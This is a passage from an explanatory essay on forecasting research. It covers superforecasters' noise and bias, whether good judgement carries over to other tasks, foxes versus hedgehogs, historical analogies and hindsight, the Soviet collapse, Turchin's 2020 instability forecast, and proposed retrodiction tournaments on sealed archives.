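They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters must give the probability of two heads, which is 25% for anyone who has seen neither toss. The table adds the Brier score each kind of forecaster would get over many rounds.

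| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads come up 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| Sees the first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The last forecaster has as much relevant information as the second. He is right whenever the first toss is tails, but when it is heads, the unrelated toss makes him certain of an answer that is wrong half the time. He is therefore wrong in a quarter of the rounds, and he does worse than someone who has seen nothing.

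In this example, the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcome (how far the two move together) are enough to measure information and noise:

information = covariance

noise = variance − covariance

For the person who sees the first toss and makes no mistake, both the variance and the covariance are 0.0625, so there is no noise. For the person misled by the unrelated toss, the covariance is also 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875, which leaves 0.125 of noise.

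Real forecasters use evidence that researchers can't see, so Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event. The event happens if the total is above zero. They treat each person's forecast as a reading of this total, and use a group's forecasts on many questions to estimate how biased, informed and noisy its readings are. They count overconfidence as noise because overconfident forecasts vary too much.

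They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions, using forecasts from 30 days before each question was settled. The next table shows how much each component lowered the superforecasters' Brier score, as a percentage of the other group's score.

| Source of the superforecasters' lead | Over untrained individuals | Over trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 23.5% | 16.9% |
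| Less bias | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| More information | 8.1% | 6.4% |

About half of the superforecasters' lead came from lower noise and less than a fifth from better information. These shares are approximate, since the model implies a Brier score of at least 0.23 for the untrained individuals, who scored 0.19. The contribution of lower bias is also uncertain. Satopää and colleagues put the probability that superforecasters were less biased at 90% in one comparison and 73% in the other.

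The project's training was meant to reduce bias, but it improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than creativity, and that earlier accounts, including Tetlock's own, had overemphasized superforecasters' skill at spotting subtle clues.

### How a better-informed specialist can lose

A specialist could know more than a superforecaster and still score worse by giving weight to irrelevant facts. An expert on Iran, for example, knows many more facts about the country than an outsider does, and some of them will be irrelevant to any given question.

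Satopää and colleagues compared superforecasters only with other participants in the tournament, so it is unknown whether specialists are better informed but noisier. The superforecasters had more information than the other participants as well as less noise. On an information scale where 1 is omniscience, they scored 0.60 and the untrained individuals scored 0.32. The intelligence agencies had also chosen varied questions to limit the value of specialised knowledge, so information would probably account for more of the difference between forecasters on questions about one technical field.

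The kind of advantage a group has matters because averaging forecasts removes noise but can't supply missing information. Suppose many forecasters see the first toss and each is misled by a different unrelated toss. If the first toss is tails, they all say 0%. If it is heads, about half say 100% and the rest say 0%, for an average of 50%. Their average forecast therefore scores 0.125, the same as a person who sees the first toss and isn't misled. A crowd that knows only the base rate scores 0.19, however large it is.

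An organisation that can afford only one adviser might therefore do best with a steady generalist, while one that can afford twenty might do better by averaging the forecasts of specialists. Averaging works this well only if the specialists' mistakes are unrelated. The errors of Tetlock's hedgehogs partly cancelled out, but specialists who all learned the same mistaken theory will make similar errors, which averaging won't remove.

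### Whether good judgement carries over to other tasks

If superforecasters succeed because they reason well, they should also do well on problems that require no knowledge of politics. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave such problems to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates. Each of their two surveys included about 340 people.

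One of the problems concerns a woman of 40 who has a routine breast scan. One per cent of such women have breast cancer. The scan is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. If her scan is positive, the chance that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.08

Many people give a much higher answer because they forget how rare the disease is. Of the superforecasters, 40% came within one percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of the other forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. Superforecasters also did best on four similar problems. But when they got a problem wrong, their answers were usually about as far off as other people's wrong answers. They seem to have been more likely to know or apply Bayes' theorem, but no better at judging probabilities without it.

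Participants also estimated what probability a phrase such as "almost certain" might mean in an intelligence report, and gave the lowest and highest plausible values. In the first survey, the superforecasters' range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, against 28 for the other forecasters and 33 for the undergraduates. Such precision should help reduce noise in forecasts.

The skills were only weakly correlated with one another (0.08 to 0.39). A combined score from all the tasks identified superforecasters much better, with correlations of 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other.

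These results support the idea that habits of thought matter, but they don't show where those habits came from. The superforecasters had worked in teams with other keen forecasters, while the less accurate forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. The superforecasters could have learned to solve problems like those in the surveys from their experience in the tournament. Also, no one in the surveys had to forecast events in an unfamiliar field, which would have been a more direct test.

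Mellers and colleagues describe superforecasters as "super-generalists". The forecasters came from professions such as law, pharmacy and photography, and none could have been an expert on every topic in the tournaments. But a pharmacist who forecasts elections does not necessarily know about more subjects than a political scientist. She is a generalist in the sense that she is forecasting outside her own field, and the surveys did not measure how broadly the superforecasters had read.

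### In defence of the hedgehog

Some scholars think that working from a single theory has advantages that Tetlock's questions missed. In 2011, Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, published replies to Gardner and Tetlock's essay on expert forecasting, including two by writers who confidently rely on one big idea.

The economist John Cochrane distinguished between predicting what will happen and predicting what a policy would change. Interest rates on long-term and short-term debt can give a good signal that a recession is coming, but a government would not necessarily prevent the recession by changing those rates. To advise the government, an economist has to understand causes. Cochrane thought that basic principles such as supply and demand were the best guide, and that people who mixed many kinds of theory ended up "hopelessly muddled". His example was Milton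 Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would end in stagflation, which is high inflation in a stagnant economy. Friedman was right, but one famous success can't show how often hedgehogs are right about the effects of policy.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed dividing the work between specialists and a formal model. He asks experts on a country who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each person wants, how much they care, how flexible they are and how much power they have. He then forecasts the result by putting these answers into a model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices, rather than by asking the experts what will happen. He wrote that the CIA and others credited such methods with being right about 90% of the time. In May 2010, he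 told investors that President Mubarak's regime in Egypt was likely to fall within a year, and Mubarak resigned the following February.

His method would remove one source of noise, since a formula always gives the same result from the same facts. But the 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. In the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, the status quo changed only about one time in five, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 80% of the time.

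Robin Hanson answered both men in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*. He found it disappointing and a little suspicious that neither had offered to help design better studies or take part in them. He argued that they should enter open competitions where foxes could try to match their accuracy. He also thought that prestigious academics had little reason to agree, since Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part.

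Bueno de Mesquita replied that he had already competed. In 2003, an American defence agency used about six quantitative methods to forecast al-Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years, and he said his method had won and cost the least. Hanson welcomed this but pointed out that the other entrants were probably hedgehogs too. Gardner and Tetlock wanted to know whether the model could beat the simple average of forecasts from the experts who had supplied its facts, not just most of those experts individually. Bueno de Mesquita said he would gladly take part in such a test.

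Cochrane's claim is harder to test. Hanson suggested scoring forecasts of the form "if the government does this, that will follow" only when the government does it. If governments adopt one in four of the policies, researchers will need about four times as many forecasts to score the same number. Gardner and Tetlock added that a forecaster can always object that the government did not carry out quite the policy he had in mind.

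A forecaster could answer every such question correctly without understanding causes. Governments tend to spend more during recessions, so a forecaster could correctly predict high unemployment after a stimulus without knowing whether the stimulus helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people forecast the results of randomised experiments, as DellaVigna and Pope did with their online workers. They could then compare foxes and hedgehogs on the kind of question that Cochrane thinks hedgehogs answer best.

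### How to separate breadth from habits

To learn whether broad knowledge or habits of thought matter more, researchers would have to measure both separately in the same people. They could recruit specialists from several fields and well-read outsiders, and give everyone the same questions, pay and chances to revise their forecasts. The specialists would forecast both inside and outside their own fields, as specialists did in Tetlock's research.

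Beforehand, everyone would take a test of in-depth knowledge in each field and another of knowledge across many subjects, including some unrelated to the questions. The researchers would judge thinking style by what people do, such as how far they revise a belief when evidence contradicts it. They should also measure general forecasting ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes an easily administered test that predicts more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast in other settings. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed the test.

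The most informative participants would be foxes who know one subject and hedgehogs who know many. An economist who has studied only Japan's central bank but readily changes her mind is a narrow fox, while a polymath who explains every event by climate is a broad hedgehog. If breadth itself helps, broadly read people should forecast better than narrow ones with the same thinking style. If habits explain the results, foxes should beat hedgehogs with the same breadth, and breadth should make little further difference. People who are open-minded or broadly knowledgeable, but not both, may be easy to find, since open-mindedness and political knowledge correlated at only about 0.13 among Mellers and colleagues' volunteers.

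The study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, far more than the 34 who forecast nuclear proliferation in 1997.

Researchers can randomise what people learn before they forecast, though they can't randomly assign people to a lifetime of broad reading. Half of the outsiders could receive a specialist's briefing on the facts, and half of the specialists could receive training in probability. If the briefing brought the outsiders level with untrained specialists, they had mainly lacked information. If the training improved the specialists' scores by making their forecasts less erratic, they had already known enough, but inconsistent judgement had made their forecasts less accurate.

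## Whether knowing history makes forecasts more accurate

No published study seems to have tested people's knowledge of history across periods and countries and then scored their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project came close when it tested its volunteers' political knowledge, but its questions were about current affairs. Historians' own work doesn't provide this evidence either, since few historians have considered making explicit predictions and testing them (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *Predicting the Past*, 2025).

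Part of the argument for historical breadth is that people who know more history have more past cases to compare with the present. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether forecasters do better when they use past cases at all.

### Forecasters who cite past cases

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined the training that the Good Judgment Project gave to randomly chosen volunteers. The training took less than an hour, and in each of the tournament's four years, trained volunteers had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers.

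By the third year, the course taught ten principles. The first was to look for a comparison class, also called a reference class. Four others, such as working out who holds power and which international norms apply, came from political science. In the fourth year, trained volunteers marked which principles they had used in each written explanation. Using comparison classes was associated with more accurate forecasts. Using the political principles was not, and one of them, seeking out other political perspectives, was associated with less accurate forecasts.

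The volunteers chose which principles to use, so people who were already good forecasters may simply have used comparison classes more often. A first-year result also suggests that past cases were not the only reason the training worked. The project randomly assigned some people to a course that covered comparison classes and others to a course on scenarios, which taught them to question assumptions and imagine the best and worst outcomes. The courses improved scores by about the same amount, 10% and 11%.

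A ticked box is also a poor record of how someone reached a forecast. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed people's written explanations instead. They trained a computer program on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The program learned to look for words such as "last", "average" and "year", and scored every other explanation on how likely it was to contain a comparison class.

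Forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster used past cases for comparison, and people who did this more often tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, so this practice could account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first group and 10% in the second. In both groups, the better forecasters also wrote more about the past and less about the future.

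The volunteers' own reports, made by ticking boxes, turned out to be a weak measure. In the project's fourth year, they correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores. Chang and colleagues therefore probably understated the link between past cases and accuracy.

These results support looking at past events, but the useful events may have been quite recent. A forecaster can find the dates of North Korea's last few missile tests in minutes, without having read any Korean history. Neither study recorded whether people already knew the cases they cited or looked them up after seeing the question. Someone who had learned to search for a base rate but had no historical education could have done just as well.

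### Eight conflicts and their analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who had proposed the seersucker theory, tested more directly whether knowing past cases helps. For *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2007), they collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over water. Participants read a description of each conflict and chose which of several decisions they thought the parties had made.

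The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Green and Armstrong also asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how often each decision would follow, to try to get them to think in base rates. Their 89 forecasts were no more accurate than 96 forecasts from novices who picked the most likely decision.

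In a companion study, *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list actual past conflicts that resembled the one in question, rate how similar each was, and say which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers. If an expert rated a teachers' strike that had ended in a compromise as most similar to the nurses' dispute, the administrator would predict a compromise, even if the expert had a hunch that the nurses would win.

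| How experts made the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

This is the best evidence that knowing past cases can improve a forecast. Imagining 100 similar situations did not improve novices' forecasts, presumably because they had no real cases to count. Experts who listed real cases did much better than experts who relied on unaided judgement. The experts already knew these cases, as Seymour Fox had known about earlier textbook projects, but they seem to have needed the procedure to make good use of them.

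The figure of 60% is harder to interpret. Experts who can think of several analogies for a conflict may be better forecasters for other reasons, and people may find it easier to think of analogies for conflicts that follow a common pattern. Direct experience also differs from broad knowledge of history, much of which covers events that no living person experienced. President Carter's advisers might have gained more from a procedure that made them list all eight earlier hostage crises than from reading about a ninth. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, even with many forecasters.

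Role-playing was more successful at predicting these conflicts than knowing past cases. In other research, Green had groups of students act out the parties' roles, and about 62% of their decisions matched the real ones. The students had no special knowledge of similar conflicts, but they may have done well because they had to react to one another as the real parties did.

### Why a good explanation can be a poor prediction

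Historians usually start from an event and look for its causes, while forecasters have to start from the causes and judge what will happen. In *Prediction of the Future Versus an Understanding of the Past* (1993), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that when an outcome is unusual, its link with an earlier condition looks stronger to someone working backwards than to someone working forwards.

Suppose a researcher has records of 1,000 governments, 200 of which had a debt crisis. Ten of the 1,000 fell to a revolution.

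| | Debt crisis | No debt crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No revolution | 192 | 798 | 990 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A historian of revolutions finds that 80% of them followed a debt crisis, compared with 19% of the cases without a revolution. That is a difference of 61 percentage points, and debt looks like a major cause. A forecaster who sees a government in a debt crisis can say only that its chance of a revolution is 4%, compared with 0.25% for a government without one. The difference is now less than 4 points. Both are describing the same table, and the historian may even be right that debt is a cause. If *a* is the share of governments with a debt crisis and *r* is the share with a revolution, the two differences are related by

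difference looking back = difference looking forward × *a*(1 − *a*) / *r*(1 − *r*)

The rarer the revolution, the larger the multiplier, which is about 16 in this example.

Dawes found that the problem gets worse when investigators can search among many possible causes. Imagine 20 conditions, such as a bad harvest or a weak king, each of which is present half the time and has nothing to do with revolutions. A historian who compares three revolutions has a 93% chance of finding at least one condition that came before all of them:

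1 − (1 − 0.5³)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

Relying on memory instead of written records makes this even worse, because people looking for a cause tend to remember the cases that fit it.

This suggests that it matters which history a forecaster knows. A person who has read about ten revolutions will know about the eight debt crises that came before a revolution but perhaps none of the 192 that did not. Broad reading would help if it included those cases, but fewer people write books about governments that borrowed too much and survived.

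*Bound to Happen* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2019) argues that historians also tend to understate how uncertain events looked at the time, which it calls "explanation bias". In one of its examples, the historian Eric Hobsbawm describes Theodore Roosevelt as heading a ruling elite that used the popularity of guns to win support for the war with Spain in 1898. Roosevelt was then only the assistant secretary of the navy. President McKinley hesitated to go to war, and many in his cabinet opposed it. Mukharji and Zeckhauser think Hobsbawm read Roosevelt's later importance and America's later empire back into the decision to go to war.

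A reader who learns history from such accounts may think that wars and crashes have clear causes, and so be too confident when the same causes seem to appear again. Mukharji and Zeckhauser argue from examples and do not measure how common the bias is. They also say that it affects almost everyone who explains the past, including economists and political scientists. A historian trained to consider rival explanations might be less prone to it than a casual reader.

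Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s showed how knowing an outcome distorts judgement. His participants read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had won, and others that the war had ended in stalemate. He then asked how likely each result had been, given only the events leading up to it. People tended to give a higher probability to the result he had told them was true. Historians nearly always know the result, so their ordinary work gives them little practice at judging how likely it was.

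Even people who know several relevant cases have to decide which one to rely on. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that the United States could fail as the French had in 1954, when they lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and then the war. Johnson and most of his other advisers preferred to compare Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had pushed back an invasion from the north. Khong concludes that leaders tend to choose analogies by surface likeness and keep using them after others point out the differences. Ball had given Johnson the better analogy, so the decision was not due to a lack of historical knowledge.

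History may still help in a way these criticisms miss. The essay *History as mind furniture* argues that history extends everyday experience to other times and places, giving readers material for their own rough theories. It mentions an officer in Iraq who had a doctorate in political science but found history more useful for understanding his surroundings. The essay also concedes that stories can hide patterns. A reader could learn how each European state won or lost territory in particular wars without noticing that, over a thousand years, states with inbred rulers regularly lost a little more.

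### Who foresaw the Soviet collapse

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the usual example of specialists failing to predict a major event. *The CIA Vindicated*, an article in The National Interest, quotes the historian Richard Pipes, who wrote that no country had ever received so much study and money, yet the experts "found themselves utterly unprepared". The article itself argues that the CIA did predict the collapse.

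The two sides can disagree partly because "predicting the collapse" may mean several things. Many Western economists noticed that Soviet growth was slowing, but a country can stagnate for decades without breaking up. Warning in early 1991 that the union might not last the year was also a much smaller achievement than warning in 1980 that it might break up.

Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, asked why social scientists and intelligence agencies had not expected the Soviet system to break down when some other people had. They examined a collection of 14 essays on the Soviet future edited in 1969 by Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser. The table shows how the contributors divided.

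| Contributors | Saw a serious possibility of breakdown | Expected the system to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars | 2 | 6 |
| Others | 4 | 2 |

Two-thirds of the non-academics saw the danger, compared with a quarter of the scholars. With only 14 people, a split at least this favourable to the non-academics would happen by chance about 16% of the time. The non-academics also weren't ordinary generalists, because the essays came from *Problems of Communism*, a journal on communist countries, and most of its contributors would have followed the subject closely.

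Lipset and Bence thought politics explained part of the difference. Ronald Reagan and the British journalist Bernard Levin were on the anti-communist right, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan came from an anti-Stalinist part of the left. All three were inclined to believe the worst about the Soviet system. Most academic specialists were left-liberals who found it harder to accept that a planned economy would fail. If this is right, strong conviction helped the successful forecasters more than wide knowledge of history did, and some of them were closer to hedgehogs than to foxes.

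Others blamed the specialists' theories but disagreed about which theory was at fault. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* blames the totalitarian model, which treated the top of the Communist Party as the only part of Soviet politics that mattered. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Perils of Russia-Watching* (1990) reports Brzezinski's view that scholars went wrong when they abandoned that model and began describing the Soviet government as if it resembled Western ones. These opposite explanations show how easy it is to find a cause for a failure after it has happened, as Dawes's argument would suggest.

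The first of these diagnoses includes a point in favour of breadth. The National Interest says that scholars compared communist societies only with one another. No established communist government had fallen from within before the late 1980s, so the base rate in that reference class was zero. Someone who compared the Soviet Union with the Habsburg and Ottoman empires would have started from a much higher base rate, since both had broken up along national lines. But Russia's empire had largely survived the revolution of 1917. Nobody has shown that people who made wider comparisons forecast the Soviet collapse more often.

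Some forecasters who expected the Soviet collapse were wrong about how it would happen. In his 1969 essay "Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?", the dissident Andrei Amalrik expected a war with China to destroy the country. Levin did better in 1977, when he predicted a peaceful revolution led by people already inside the Soviet system. He suggested it would happen on 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille.

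Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes like these. Nobody seems to have compiled all the forecasts made by the people credited with foreseeing the Soviet collapse, so their rate of false alarms is unknown.

In an imaginary example, a prophet says every January from 1950 to 1991 that the Soviet Union has an 80% chance of collapsing within ten years, while a sceptic says 10%. The prophet is wrong the first 32 times and right the last ten.

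| Forecasts counted | Prophet's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 1991 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 1950 to 1991 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A journalist who interviewed both forecasters in 1992 would probably have admired the one who always predicted a crisis, although the one who never did had a much better record. Neither had shown any ability to tell when a crisis was more likely, because each gave the same answer every year. A forecaster with insight would have raised the probability as the crisis approached.

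Living under communism did not make its collapse easy to foresee. The New York Review of Books describes a poll that asked East Germans, four months after their government fell, whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it came as a complete surprise. The true share who had expected it was probably even smaller, since hindsight would have led some people to misremember.

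### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In the Soviet case, people looked for successful forecasts after the event. Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who turned to studying history with mathematical models, published his forecast in advance. In a letter to *Nature* in early 2010, he wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and Western Europe.

Turchin based the forecast on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain early modern revolutions and rebellions. According to the theory, unrest becomes more likely when living standards stagnate, when too many ambitious people compete for a limited number of elite positions, and when the state is in financial trouble and people no longer trust it. Turchin combined measures of these pressures into one number:

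political stress = popular distress × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Political stress is the product of the three pressures, so a rise in one increases the effect of the others. If each rises by half, stress more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). In the United States, Turchin pointed to stagnant wages, a growing number of graduates with advanced degrees, and rising public debt.

He also relied on a 50-year cycle, in which American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak seemed due around 2020. He later published the data behind this claim, a set of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events between 1780 and 2010. Three peaks provide only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle, and there had been no such peak around 1820. The stress index is the more convincing part of his method, because researchers can separately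 measure the conditions it uses to predict unrest.

Turchin and the historian Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in a 2020 article in *PLOS ONE* and concluded that it had been correct. Using an international database of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other large Western European countries. In the summer of 2020, the United States had some of the largest protests in its history.

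Turchin's forecast was right about the direction, and he published it early enough for others to check it. But he gave no probability and no figure for how much instability would grow, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. He was also one of the two people who judged it. Protests also increased in many other parts of the world during the 2010s, from the Arab countries to Hong Kong and Chile. A common cause, such as the spread of smartphones and social media, could have produced some of the rise in the West without the pressures in Turchin's model. A better test would check whether, across many countries, unrest grew most where the index had been highest.

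A single success should also change a sceptic's mind only a little. Suppose she gives the theory a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, she thinks unrest had an 80% chance of growing, and if it is wrong, a 50% chance. After seeing unrest grow, she should raise her confidence in the theory to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Some critics object to the whole approach. Dingxin Zhao, a sociologist who also trained as an insect ecologist, told *The Atlantic* in 2020 that he sympathised with Turchin but thought that people from the natural sciences could make big mistakes. Human beings adapt their strategies far more flexibly than other species. If a government reads a forecast of unrest and raises wages or cuts its debts, the forecast may fail even though the theory behind it is sound. Turchin accepts that societies can avoid such crises, which makes his theory more plausible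 but also harder to refute.

Turchin's success is better evidence that historical data improves forecasts than that reading history does. He compared many societies over long periods, as advocates of breadth recommend, but he used a model and a database to do it. He also explained most of what he saw with one theory, as a hedgehog would. Someone who had read as widely but hadn't used his model might have expected something quite different.

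### Testing historians on sealed archives

Ten- or 25-year forecasts are a slow way to find out who has good historical judgement. Gill and colleagues, who include Tetlock and the historian Marc Trachtenberg, propose testing historians with retrodictions instead. A retrodiction is a testable prediction about something in the past that the predictor does not yet know, such as what a closed file contains.

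The Cuban missile crisis would have provided a good question. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy presented himself as an important voice for restraint among his brother's advisers. The historian Arthur Schlesinger supported this account in a 1978 biography, partly because Robert Kennedy's personal papers seemed to confirm it. According to Mukharji and Zeckhauser, the president's secret recordings later showed that Robert had been less important and less dovish than the memoir suggested. If historians had been asked before the release whether the tapes would support the memoir, one who trusted it and said 90% would have scored 0.81, and one who said 30% would have scored 0.09.

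Archives regularly create such opportunities. Britain's National Archives keeps many government documents closed for 20 years, and historians often know that a file exists without knowing what it contains. Some scholars have already made retrodictions on their own. In 2000, the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth published specific predictions of what Soviet archives would reveal about why Moscow retreated at the end of the Cold War.

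In a retrodiction tournament, organisers would collect newly released documents that the participants had not seen. Suppose one is a file from 2005 on whether Britain should replace its nuclear-armed submarines. The organisers would describe the background and ask, for example, whether the Treasury had advised delaying the decision. Each participant would give a probability and explain their reasoning. The organisers would already know the answer, so they could score everyone the same day. With many files from different countries and decades, they could see whether the same people kept doing well.

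Participants could answer questions both inside and outside their own periods, as Tetlock's experts did with their fields. If historians of modern Britain did well on the British file but no better than anyone else on a French one, that would be evidence that specialised knowledge helps. If widely read historians did well on files from many periods, including ones they had never studied, that would be some of the first direct evidence that broad knowledge helps. Gill and colleagues suggest inviting social scientists and non-experts too, and comparing them with the historians would show how much historical training adds.

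Nobody knows whether foxes are better than hedgehogs at predicting the past. Gill and colleagues suggest starting with Hobsbawm, a Marxist who believed that Marxism helped him understand history, though his critics thought it clouded his judgement. Researchers could look through his books for claims that went beyond the evidence he had, and check them against documents released since. A theory like Marxism can fill many gaps in the record consistently, so a hedgehog might be better at predicting the past than at forecasting elections. But a few claims by one historian would show little about hedgehogs in general, whereas a tournament could include many people with similar theories.

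The choice of documents could bias the results. Files that surprise historians attract the most attention, so if organisers picked famous revelations, forecasters in general would seem less accurate than they are, and those who habitually bet against the accepted view would have an advantage. Choosing files at random would avoid this, but would still miss documents that officials destroyed or still refuse to release, which may be the ones that would have surprised historians most.

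Gill and colleagues published their proposal in December 2025 without any results from a retrodiction tournament, and no one appears to have published any since. Even a clear result would not show how well the winners could forecast. A historian guessing the contents of a file from 2005 knows what the government did in the following years and can reason backwards from it, which Dawes found misleadingly easy. To test whether the participants can also forecast, the organisers would have to ask them about events that have not happened yet.
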